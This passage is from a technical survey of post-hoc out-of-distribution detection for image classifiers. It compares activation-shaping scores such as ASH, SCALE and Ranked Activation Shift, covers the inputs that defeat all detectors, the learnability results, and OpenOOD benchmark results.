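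ASH needs no training data because it sets its pruning threshold at a percentile of each input's own activations. When Djurisic and colleagues instead applied one threshold, computed from the training set, to every image, the FPR95 of ASH-S rose from 22.80% to 54.74%, almost as bad as plain energy. ASH-S therefore seems to depend much more on the relative sizes of an input's activations than on their absolute size. Djurisic and colleagues conjectured that pruning cleans up redundant features, and invited others to find an explanation.

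### A spiky and a broad vector

A small example shows what the shaping methods respond to. Take two inputs with six activations each:

- Spiky: (0, 0, 1, 2, 9, 8)
- Broad: (3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4)

Both inputs' activations sum to 20. If the predicted class gives every unit a weight of 1 and has no bias, its logit is also 20 for both inputs, so the top logit can't separate them. The next table gives the logit after each operation, with a clipping limit of 5 for ReAct and the two largest activations kept for the others. SCALE, a later method, uses the same factor as ASH-S but removes no activations.

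| Operation | Spiky | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| ReAct | 13 | 20 |
| ASH-P | 17 | 8 |
| ASH-B | 20 | 20 |
| ASH-S | 55 | 97 |
| SCALE | 65 | 244 |

Clipping removes 7 from the spiky vector and nothing from the broad one. Scaling also favours the broad vector, because the scaling factor is larger when activity is spread over more units. The two largest activations make up 17 of the spiky vector's total of 20, so its factor is exp(20/17), or about 3.2. In the broad vector they make up only 8 of 20, so its factor is exp(20/8), or about 12.2.

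Both operations therefore help only if ID inputs have broader activations than OOD inputs. If ID inputs had the spikier activations instead, the same operations would lower their scores relative to those of OOD inputs.

Pruning alone has the opposite effect, since it removes more than half of the broad vector's sum but little of the spiky one's. The exponential in ASH-S outweighs this. If the factor were the plain ratio, ASH-S would only restore each vector's original sum of 20. Djurisic and colleagues tried this version and measured a mean AUROC of 92.31%, against 95.12% with the exponential.

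### SCALE: keeping every activation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that the scaling in ASH-S does the useful work and that the pruning gets in its way. SCALE computes

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest activations)

and multiplies the whole feature vector by exp(r) before the last layer. "Largest" means above a percentile of that input's activations. Xu and colleagues used the 85th, so about 300 of ResNet-50's 2,048 activations count as largest.

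If no activation is negative, r is at least 1 and every logit grows by a factor of at least 2.7, apart from the bias. The top logit then usually dominates the energy score, which becomes roughly exp(r) times the original top logit. Like NNGuide, SCALE in effect multiplies two measurements. In the example, the broad vector keeps the higher score unless its original top logit is less than about a quarter of the spiky vector's.

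Multiplying all the activations by the same number also keeps the logits in the same order, so SCALE shouldn't change the predicted class. Strictly speaking, this holds only without biases, which SCALE doesn't rescale, but the difference is too small to show in the accuracy on ImageNet:

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 76.18% |
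| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 75.58% |
| ASH-S | 79.63% | 96.47% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 76.18% |

On the test sets of Zhang and colleagues, SCALE improves on ASH-S by 1.7 points for near-OOD images and performs about the same for far-OOD images.

Xu and colleagues justify the factor with a model in which both ID and OOD activations follow rectified Gaussians. If the mean divided by the standard deviation is higher for ID activations, then for some range of percentiles the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total in ID inputs. The factor is then larger for ID inputs, and pruning removes a larger share of their total activation. Without its skew, ReAct's model meets this condition, because it gives OOD activations the same underlying mean and a wider spread.

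The argument implies that pruning should hurt wherever scaling helps. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet fell steadily as they pruned more. But Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-P beat the energy score by almost 3 points of AUROC with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The sum of the activations is only a proxy for the logit, because real class weights can be positive or negative. Small activations whose weights have mixed signs may add more noise than evidence, so removing them could help even though the sum falls.

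SCALE's factor can also mislead, because it depends on activations that have zero weight in the last layer. In the two-class example, suppose the ratio is the sum of all three features divided by the largest one. The typical input (8, 3, 1) has a ratio of 12/8 and a factor of 4.5, while the off-axis input (8, 3, 4) has a ratio of 15/8 and a factor of 6.5. The unusually active third feature raises the factor, so SCALE rates the off-axis input as more familiar than the typical one.

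### Success on ImageNet and failure on CIFAR-10

In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, ASH had the best far-OOD result of any post-hoc score on ImageNet and one of the worst results on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs:

| Training data and network | OOD data | MSP | Energy | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Far | 85.23% | 89.47% | 93.67% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Near | 76.02% | 75.89% | 77.38% | 78.17% |
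| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Far | 90.73% | 91.21% | 90.42% | 78.49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Near | 88.03% | 87.58% | 87.11% | 75.27% |

ASH does almost as badly on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets as on its near-OOD sets, and on ImageNet it beats MSP on both kinds, so the difficulty of near-OOD images doesn't explain its failure on CIFAR-10.

Djurisic and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 96.61% on CIFAR-10, but they used ASH-S on a DenseNet and other test sets, including the resized LSUN images, which contain artefacts. Even there, ASH-S didn't help on every test set. It lowered the FPR95 on Textures from the energy score's 56.12% to 24.34% but raised it on Places365 from 39.40% to 48.45%.

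Results also depend on the shaping variant. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested several shaping methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the same near-OOD and far-OOD sets. ASH-B had a mean AUROC of 77.50%, almost exactly the average of Zhang and colleagues' ASH results, so those are probably for ASH-B. ASH-S reached 82.90% and SCALE 85.18%, both well below energy's 90.00%.

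The activations themselves provide a better explanation. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size and averaged them rank by rank. On ImageNet, the strongest activations were higher for OOD images than for ID images, and the weak ones were lower, as in the spiky vector. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was reversed. OOD images had the broader activations, so scaling by exp(r) raises their scores more than those of ID images. This may be because a network trained to near-perfect accuracy on only ten classes learns a few strong features for each class, and unfamiliar images activate those features only weakly.

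The condition in Xu and colleagues' proof doesn't predict the results as well. Guglielmo and Masana found that it fails in three of Zhang and colleagues' four set-ups, and that in those three, ID inputs get the smaller factor at most percentiles. Yet SCALE beat energy in every set-up except CIFAR-10, so it must have helped in at least two where the condition fails. The ratio of mean to standard deviation summarises all the activations in one number, and detection may depend on details it misses, such as the class weights.

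### Features that can be negative

ResNets end with a ReLU, so their penultimate features are never negative. Many newer networks don't have this final ReLU. Guglielmo and Masana list ten accurate ImageNet models, of which only a RegNet and a ResNet have features that can't be negative. The others include both transformers and convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt and EfficientNet.

Negative activations break the scaling factor, because it then depends mainly on them and no longer measures how broadly positive activity is spread. For example, (−1, 0, 1, 1, 4, 5) and (−5, −4, −2, 1, 4, 5) have the same three largest activations. The first sums to 10, so with the two largest kept its ratio is 10/9 and its factor is 3.0. The second sums to −1, so its ratio is −1/9 and its factor is 0.9, which shrinks the vector instead of enlarging it.

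Here are Guglielmo and Masana's mean AUROCs on ImageNet for four networks of this kind:

| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 72.35% | 79.12% | 22.32% | 22.68% | 68.64% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | 31.68% | 32.59% | 60.10% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 16.89% | 26.86% | 65.22% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 63.24% | 56.18% | 59.05% |

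On ViT-B, ASH-S scores the OOD image as more in-distribution than the ID image in 77% of pairs, which is much worse than guessing. *CORE* (2026) also reports that ASH fails on this architecture, but with performance near chance. It argues that ASH relies on sparse activations, which transformers don't have.

In Guglielmo and Masana's results, pruning seems to do more harm than the ratio on ViT-B and the ConvNeXts, although they attribute these failures to the ratio. ASH-P prunes without using the ratio and does as badly as ASH-S or worse. SCALE uses the ratio without pruning and loses less than 4 points on ViT-B.

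Pruning hurts because ASH removes the lowest values, and these now include strongly negative ones. If a class gives a weight of −2 to a unit with an activation of −5, that unit adds 10 to the class's logit, and ASH removes that contribution. Djurisic and colleagues had argued that pruning by value was justified because penultimate activations are never negative. ReAct avoids the problem by changing only the highest values, and it improves on energy for all four networks. However, Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct and ASH, their two best scores on ResNet-50, did much worse on ViT-B and Swin.

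A check on validation data could have caught the worst of these failures. ASH-P with no pruning is the energy score, so a search that included that setting could have selected it and matched the energy score's 72.35% for ViT-B.

Several papers try to fix or replace the scaling factor. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes an earlier fix that sets negative activations to zero before computing the factor. It argues that this discards information, and proposes a factor that keeps the magnitude of negative activations. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead derives a function applied to each activation separately, and reports the lowest false-positive rate among the methods it compares on two vision transformers.

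### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana propose a method that works whether or not the features can be negative. Ranked Activation Shift, or RAS, has three steps:

1. Sort the activations of each training image by size, then average across images, rank by rank. The result is a reference profile with one value per rank.
2. For a new input, replace its largest activation with the largest value in the profile, its second largest with the second value, and so on. Each unit keeps its rank but takes a new value.
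3. Compute the logits and the energy score from the new vector.

RAS has no settings to tune and needs no labels or OOD images. A few ID images are enough to build a useful profile. It barely changes the classifier's accuracy, which fell from 76.17% to 76.04% on ResNet-50 and stayed at 81.14% on ViT-B.

After the replacement, every input has the same set of values in a different order, so the difference between spiky and broad vectors disappears. RAS thus gives up the evidence that SCALE relies on. One would expect it to do better where that evidence misleads, as on CIFAR-10, and worse where it helps, as on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The mean AUROCs fit this:

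| Training data and network | Energy | Best other shaping method | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% (ASH-P) | 90.24% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 81.52% (ASH-S) | 82.09% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 90.51% (ASH-S) | 89.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 90.42% (SCALE) | 86.55% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% (ReAct) | 83.78% |
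| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% (ReAct) | 83.31% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% (ReAct) | 84.86% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 72.35% | 79.12% (ReAct) | 81.48% |

Guglielmo and Masana say RAS beats every other shaping method in all cases but ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This is true for FPR95, but on AUROC RAS also loses on the 200-class version of ImageNet and on EfficientNet. RAS still improves on energy in every row, which no other shaping method does.

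The improvement comes from less variation in the scores, not from a wider gap between the ID and OOD averages. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the gap in mean energy shrank from 4.85 to 4.39, but the standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images, so the two groups overlapped less.

Guglielmo and Masana separately tested lowering the activations above the profile, much as ReAct does, and raising those below it. On ImageNet, each change alone improved AUROC by about 2 points over energy, and both together improved it by 2.9. On CIFAR-10, lowering the high activations improved AUROC by 1.5 points, but making both changes improved it by only 0.2, because raising the low activations made house numbers and handwritten digits harder to detect.

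The same replacement can be applied before computing a distance score. RAS gives every vector the same length, as Mahalanobis++ does, and also fixes the individual values. On the ordinary ResNet-50, where dividing by length had made both Mahalanobis scores worse, RAS improved both. It lowered the mean FPR95 from 49.5% to 48.9% for the plain distance and from 62.5% to 49.8% for the relative distance.

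## Which inputs defeat all of these scores?

A better formula can improve detection a lot without changing the network, as RAS does on transformers, but some inputs stay hard for every score. If the network gives a new class the same features as a known class, no score computed from those features can tell the two apart. A score can also miss a new class whose features differ, if the difference lies in directions the score gives little weight.

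Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish these two causes with an oracle. They train a linear classifier on the features of labelled ID and OOD images, then measure how well it separates held-out images from both sets. No detector in use has labelled examples of the OOD images it must detect, so the oracle measures what information the features contain, not what a detector could achieve. Its result isn't a strict upper limit either, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

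Li and colleagues ran the test on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of new classes from ImageNet-21K, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. The features also contained information that the Mahalanobis distance did not use. When they restricted the distance to a few principal components, chosen using the OOD images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But on one of the transformers, the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing the right components therefore requires knowing which new classes to expect.

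### New classes that resemble known ones

Rozumnyi and colleagues' 655 mislabelled ImageNet images are the hardest of the test sets they compared, and the way they collected them explains much of the difficulty. An earlier relabelling project, ReImageNet, had reviewed all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators judged each of these independently, using five kinds of evidence:

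- a description of the image by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed. They found that 962 images showed an ImageNet class and could not agree on a label for another 980. The remaining 655 show 522 different things outside the 1,000 classes. More than half are close relatives of the labelled class, such as another breed or another species of the same genus.

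Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc scores on eight classifiers. The table gives the lowest FPR95 for six of the classifiers. A linear probe is a frozen network with a new last layer trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Pretraining before ImageNet | Best score | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K labels | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 69.2% |
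| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K labels | Mahalanobis++ | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g, linear probe | Images without labels | ViM | 68.7% |
| EVA02-L | Images without labels, then ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, linear probe | Images without labels | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 64.4% |

No combination got an FPR95 below 64.4%, even though Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each network after seeing the results. On NINCO, also a near-OOD set, the best score on EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 16.9%. So an image isn't necessarily this hard to detect just because it belongs to a new class similar to a known one.

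One difference is that the people who built ImageNet had mistaken all of these images for a known class. Another is that the images come from the same collection process as the ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that other benchmarks take their OOD images from elsewhere, which may add visual differences that a detector can exploit.

ImageNet's training set probably also contains images of this kind, because its images were collected in a similar way. If 1.3% of them show no known class, as in the validation set, the network has learned to assign about 16,000 such images to known classes. A high score for a Denison barb would then partly reflect other mislabelled fish in the training set.

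Further tests suggest that some networks do represent the difference. Vision-language models compare an image with written class names instead of using a trained last layer. With only the 1,000 ImageNet names, the best logit-based score for each of eight such models had a mean FPR95 of 77.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then added names from outside ImageNet and scored each image by the share of its total similarity that went to the ImageNet names. These are the mean results:

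| Added names | Mean FPR95 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| General vocabulary, chosen to be far from the ImageNet classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 20 close relatives of each class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the objects in the test images | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The last row uses the answers, so it is an oracle, not a detector. It shows that these models' features separate most of the images once the right names are available. But the models learned from captions, which probably named many of the same objects. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet may have no features that distinguish one fish from the other.

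### Known classes that look different

A detector can also fail by rejecting familiar objects. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a "full-spectrum" test, which adds covariate-shifted images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to the in-distribution test set and keeps the OOD images the same. Most methods lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC, because they give low scores to blurred or stylised images of known classes.

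The pooled figures understate how badly the scores do on the shifted images. The ID side contains about 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 shifted ones, and the AUROC of a pooled set is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by size. One can therefore work out the figure for the shifted images alone:

| Method | Ordinary ID images | Ordinary and shifted images | Shifted images alone (calculated) |
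|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 47% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 50% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 53% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 60% |

SHE compares the features with stored patterns for each class, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient. MOS, which groups the classes during training and so isn't post-hoc, had the smallest drop of all the methods. With MSP, an image of a new class outranks a shifted image of a known class slightly more than half the time.

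This happens because a change in appearance can affect the features in the same way a new class does. Blur removes the fine texture of fur, and a sketch never had any, so the features that a dog normally activates are weaker. The logits fall, and the features move away from those of the training images. The weak input in the two-class example could be a sketch of class A or a photograph of something new, and we can't tell which from its features.

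Whether these rejections are mistakes depends on what the detector is for. The classifier's accuracy falls from 76.18% on ordinary images to 54.35% on ordinary and shifted images together, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. Zhang and colleagues object that flagging shifted images stops the system from using its ability to generalise. But if the classifier gets about two thirds of them wrong, the warning may still be useful, just as low MSP scores are useful on other difficult images.

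Training on more varied images helps somewhat. AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, raised SHE's pooled near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66% and MSP's from 60.79% to 63.14%. The larger gain for SHE suggests that the features learned with AugMix separate style from class better than the softmax probabilities do. However, AugMix changes the network, so it can't be used when the classifier is fixed.

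Backgrounds can cause both kinds of mistake at once. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a classifier whose training images mostly show dogs on grass, foxes among autumn leaves and wolves in snow. If the network treats grass as evidence for "dog", it can give a high softmax probability to a cat on grass and a low one to a dog in snow. An earlier study they cite found that all the scores it tested performed worse as the link between background and class grew stronger.

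Their post-hoc remedy, SPROD, gives each class several mean feature vectors instead of one:

1. Assign each training image to the nearest class mean, using features of unit length.
2. Within each class, compute separate means for the correctly assigned images and for each group of images assigned to the same wrong class.
3. Reassign the images of the class to the nearest of these means, then recompute the means.
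4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest mean of any class.

A dog in snow may then be close to a mean computed from other dogs in snow, even if it is far from the average dog. Zohrabi and colleagues report an average AUROC 4.7 points higher than the second-best method's on test sets with misleading backgrounds. Part of the failure on such images therefore comes from the score rather than the features.

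### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Classifiers trained on a single kind of image often fail to reject even very different images, such as a holiday photograph given to a classifier of stained tissue samples. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied eight datasets that each contain one kind of image, including tissue slides, satellite pictures, rocks and yoga poses. They found that ordinary classifiers trained on such data can have an FPR95 above 50% even under extreme shifts.

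They call the cause domain-sensitivity collapse. In ImageNet, water or sky in an image helps identify the class, so training preserves features for them. In a tissue dataset, every image is a stained slide, so recognising stained slides doesn't help distinguish the classes. The classification loss doesn't reward keeping that information, and weight decay tends to remove it. Variation in the features then shrinks to the few directions that separate the classes.

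Yang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the features effectively span. In six of the eight datasets, it was close to the number of classes, although the ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. It was much higher for the rock and waste datasets, probably because images within each class vary so much that the network can't suppress the variation without losing accuracy.

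Their theorems explain why this kind of collapse affects so many scores. If ID and OOD features look alike in the directions that separate the classes, and both vary very little in the other directions, then the KNN score must have similar distributions for ID and OOD inputs. The same holds for MSP and energy if the other directions also have no effect on the last layer's output. Much of this conclusion is already contained in the assumption that the OOD features resemble the ID features.

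In practice, OOD features don't fully match ID features. Yang and colleagues found that OOD features extended further outside the class directions than ID features did in 38 of 40 tests on ordinary classifiers. Because OOD features usually retain some trace of the unfamiliar domain, it matters how the score treats small differences.

In the two-class example, let the third feature represent the kind of image, and suppose that training shrinks all variation in it by a factor of 100. The off-axis input then exceeds the class mean by 0.03 instead of 3, and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The deviation is still six standard deviations, so it still adds 36 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. But many implementations add a small constant to the variances to make the inversion more stable, and adding 0.01 reduces the contribution from 36 to 0.09. KNN doesn't divide by the variance,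 so a difference of 0.03 barely changes its score. If training had removed the variation completely, no score could recover it.

Richer features solve this problem for images from other domains, but not for new classes from the same domain. Yang and colleagues also tested features from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on many kinds of image. The FPR95 was 1.09% for other domains and 81.21% for new classes. DINOv2's features can distinguish a tissue slide from a photograph, but they don't emphasise the differences between tissue types needed to detect a new tissue class.

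To fix this, they train the classifier to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's features unrelated to class. On ResNet-50, this lowered the mean FPR95 for images from other domains by 11.6 points with the Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 with ViM and 12.9 with KNN. Starting from a pretrained network isn't enough, because ordinary fine-tuning on a single domain gradually brings the collapse back.

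### Novelty that the network never encoded

Li and colleagues think that failures like these come from the basic approach of using a classifier as a detector. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what distinguishes cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has some of the features that mark a cat, the classifier may confidently label it a cat, although the two look nothing alike. Feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the prediction among the known classes is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

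In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested on dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and the two groups overlapped almost completely in a plot of the features.

This experiment supports a weaker claim than the aeroplane example does. Dogs look like cats, so the result shows that the scores can miss a new class if it resembles a known one. It doesn't show that they often miss plainly different objects. Li and colleagues have better evidence for that in the "striped" category of Textures, on which logit-based scores did no better than chance. The single-domain results also support it.

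One of their language tests is also open to question. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from two other datasets. Uncertainty-based scores accepted more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a detector should accept them under the class-based definition. The other dataset, QNLI, pairs questions with possible answers, and the scores accepted more than 92% of those.

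Dietterich and Guyer offer a related explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022). They propose that detectors based on deep networks succeed by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, a photograph of a lorry gets a low score from an animal classifier because it lacks fur, eyes and legs, whether or not the network can represent wheels. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also calls MSP a familiarity score.

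The hypothesis accounts for both kinds of error described above. The detector rejects a blurred dog because some familiar features are missing, and accepts a new fish because it has nearly all the features of a known fish. The hypothesis also fits the behaviour of the energy score in the two-class example, where the weak input gets a low score but the off-axis input does not.

It fits the feature-based scores less well. Mahalanobis distance and ViM give the off-axis input a low score because something is present that normally isn't. ReAct was also designed to address unusually high activations. But these methods can only detect novelty that affects the features the network has already learned.

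How often the missing information is really absent from the network is an empirical matter. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined it in classifiers of documents, text and images. He measured how each network's output changes when parts of it are switched off, then compared detectors that use only ID data with a linear reader trained on labelled ID and OOD examples. These are two of his AUROCs for new classes withheld from training:

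| Classifier | New class | Detectors using only ID data | Reader with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | Scientific papers | 82–86% | 96% |
| Newsgroup posts | Posts about Mac hardware | 51–60% | 88% |

For the Mac posts, the network's responses contain a strong signal, yet the detectors perform barely better than chance. So the network may have encoded the novelty even when a detector fails completely. The labelled reader does have an advantage that no post-hoc score can match, though, because it learns from examples of the new class which differences matter.

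### What familiar data cannot reveal

Another of Li and colleagues' examples shows why that advantage matters even when the ID distribution is known exactly. Inputs have a single feature, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. A detector that scores each input by its true ID density gives 2 and −2 the same score, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A detector that gives lower scores to larger values reaches 92.1%.

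The better detector relies on knowing where the OOD inputs lie. If their mean is −2 instead of 2, its AUROC falls to 7.9%, while the density score's stays at 85.5%. The ID data are identical in both cases, so no amount of ID data can show which detector is better. Density is a reasonable score when it isn't known which side the OOD inputs will come from, even though it isn't the best score for either side.

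Fang and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their setting, an algorithm sees only labelled ID data and chooses a classifier from a given family, where each classifier can also reject an input as OOD. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best classifier in the family as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of ID and OOD data under consideration.

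If those combinations include every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice about what to reject. The proof uses cases where ID and OOD data overlap, as in the example with one feature. In such cases, the best trade-off between the two kinds of error depends on OOD data that the algorithm never sees.

Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the family has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) and its members can accept arbitrarily many different inputs. Such a family can't match the boundary of every possible ID distribution, and which errors at the boundary do the least harm again depends on the OOD data. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower assumptions, for instance when the number of possible inputs is finite and the family is rich enough. The number of possible digital images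 is finite, but far too large for that result to help in practice.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but they don't rule out good performance in a particular one. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to the usual evaluation measures and note that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, question the requirement that the same amount of training data be enough for every problem. Without that requirement, several of the negative results become positive.

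Adding OOD examples to the training data provides some of the missing information, but only about inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third "OOD" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### How much richer features recover

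Pretraining lets a network learn features from data beyond those that define its classes, which can improve OOD detection. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan showed that a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K raised the AUROC from the previous best of about 85% to more than 96%, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data.

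ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of animal and vehicle, so the transformer had probably learned to recognise most of CIFAR-10's classes during pretraining, even though they weren't among the classifier's labels. The result is still useful to someone whose unfamiliar inputs are everyday objects, but it is a poor guide to inputs that the pretraining data lack, such as a new industrial defect.

Features learned without labels can also bring this benefit. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ViT-B trained on ImageNet with a DINOv2 network of the same size, to which they added only a linear last layer. The DINOv2 version did better on near-OOD and far-OOD data in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, and it also classified more accurately. Better features therefore made the network less likely to miss new classes and less likely to reject familiar ones that look different.

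Larger networks and more data continue to help, though slowly on the hardest images. Li and colleagues found that even with their largest DINOv2 model, the oracle still had an error of more than 5 points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best post-hoc score fell well short of the oracle at every model size, and choosing features with the help of the OOD images closed much of that gap. Scaling up therefore leaves errors that come from the scores as well as errors that come from the features.

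A score can be useful without a guarantee. On EVA02-L, the best of the 21 scores accepts 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants and 5.8% of the images in OpenImage-O at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The network's features separate both sets from ImageNet's classes, although it was not trained to recognise either set as unfamiliar. On the 655 mislabelled images, the best score still rejects 35%, seven times as many as a detector that rejected 5% of all images at random.

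## Do newer scores beat the simple baselines?

ViM, KNN, ASH and other newer scores have each beaten the simple baselines (MSP with or without a calibration temperature, the maximum logit and energy) by a wide margin on some test. The common claim that the simple scores remain competitive is therefore false if it means that no newer score ever beats them, but it is easier to defend if it means that none does so reliably. On that reading, someone who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, or whose network differs from the one in the original paper, can't count on a gain from a newer score.

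Tajwar and colleagues had already raised this doubt in 2021. Their paper, *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the methods performed inconsistently across datasets. Three scores on three small datasets are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but later comparisons cover far more scores and datasets.

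### One protocol for every score

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent choice of test sets, so results from different papers were hard to compare. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, fixes the network, the test sets and the tuning images for each of four training sets:

| Training data | Network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | OOD images for tuning |
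|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

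The benchmark uses three training runs of each ResNet-18. For the full ImageNet it uses one published ResNet-50, so those results have no standard deviation. If a score has settings, an automatic search keeps the ones with the best AUROC on the tuning images. The benchmark then averages the test AUROC over the sets in each group, which gives NINCO as much weight as the much larger SSB-hard.

The tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies a far-OOD test set. Their classes are deliberately kept out of the test, but tuning on them still favours settings that suit varied and fairly easy photographs. ASH, ReAct and KNN might do somewhat better on near-OOD images if tuned for them, whereas MSP and the maximum logit have nothing to tune.

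These are the AUROCs for the main scores on three of the four training sets:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 83.34% | 90.13% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| MSP with a calibration temperature | 88.09% | 90.97% | 83.69% | 90.82% | 77.14% | 87.56% |
| Maximum logit | 87.52% | 91.10% | 82.90% | 91.11% | 76.46% | 89.57% |
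| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 82.50% | 90.86% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20% | 89.72% | 61.93% | 74.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 92.20% | 82.57% | 88.06% | 76.99% | 86.38% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 81.57% | 93.16% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 78.68% | 91.26% | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 81.87% | 92.31% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
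| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 82.38% | 93.90% | 78.17% | 95.74% |

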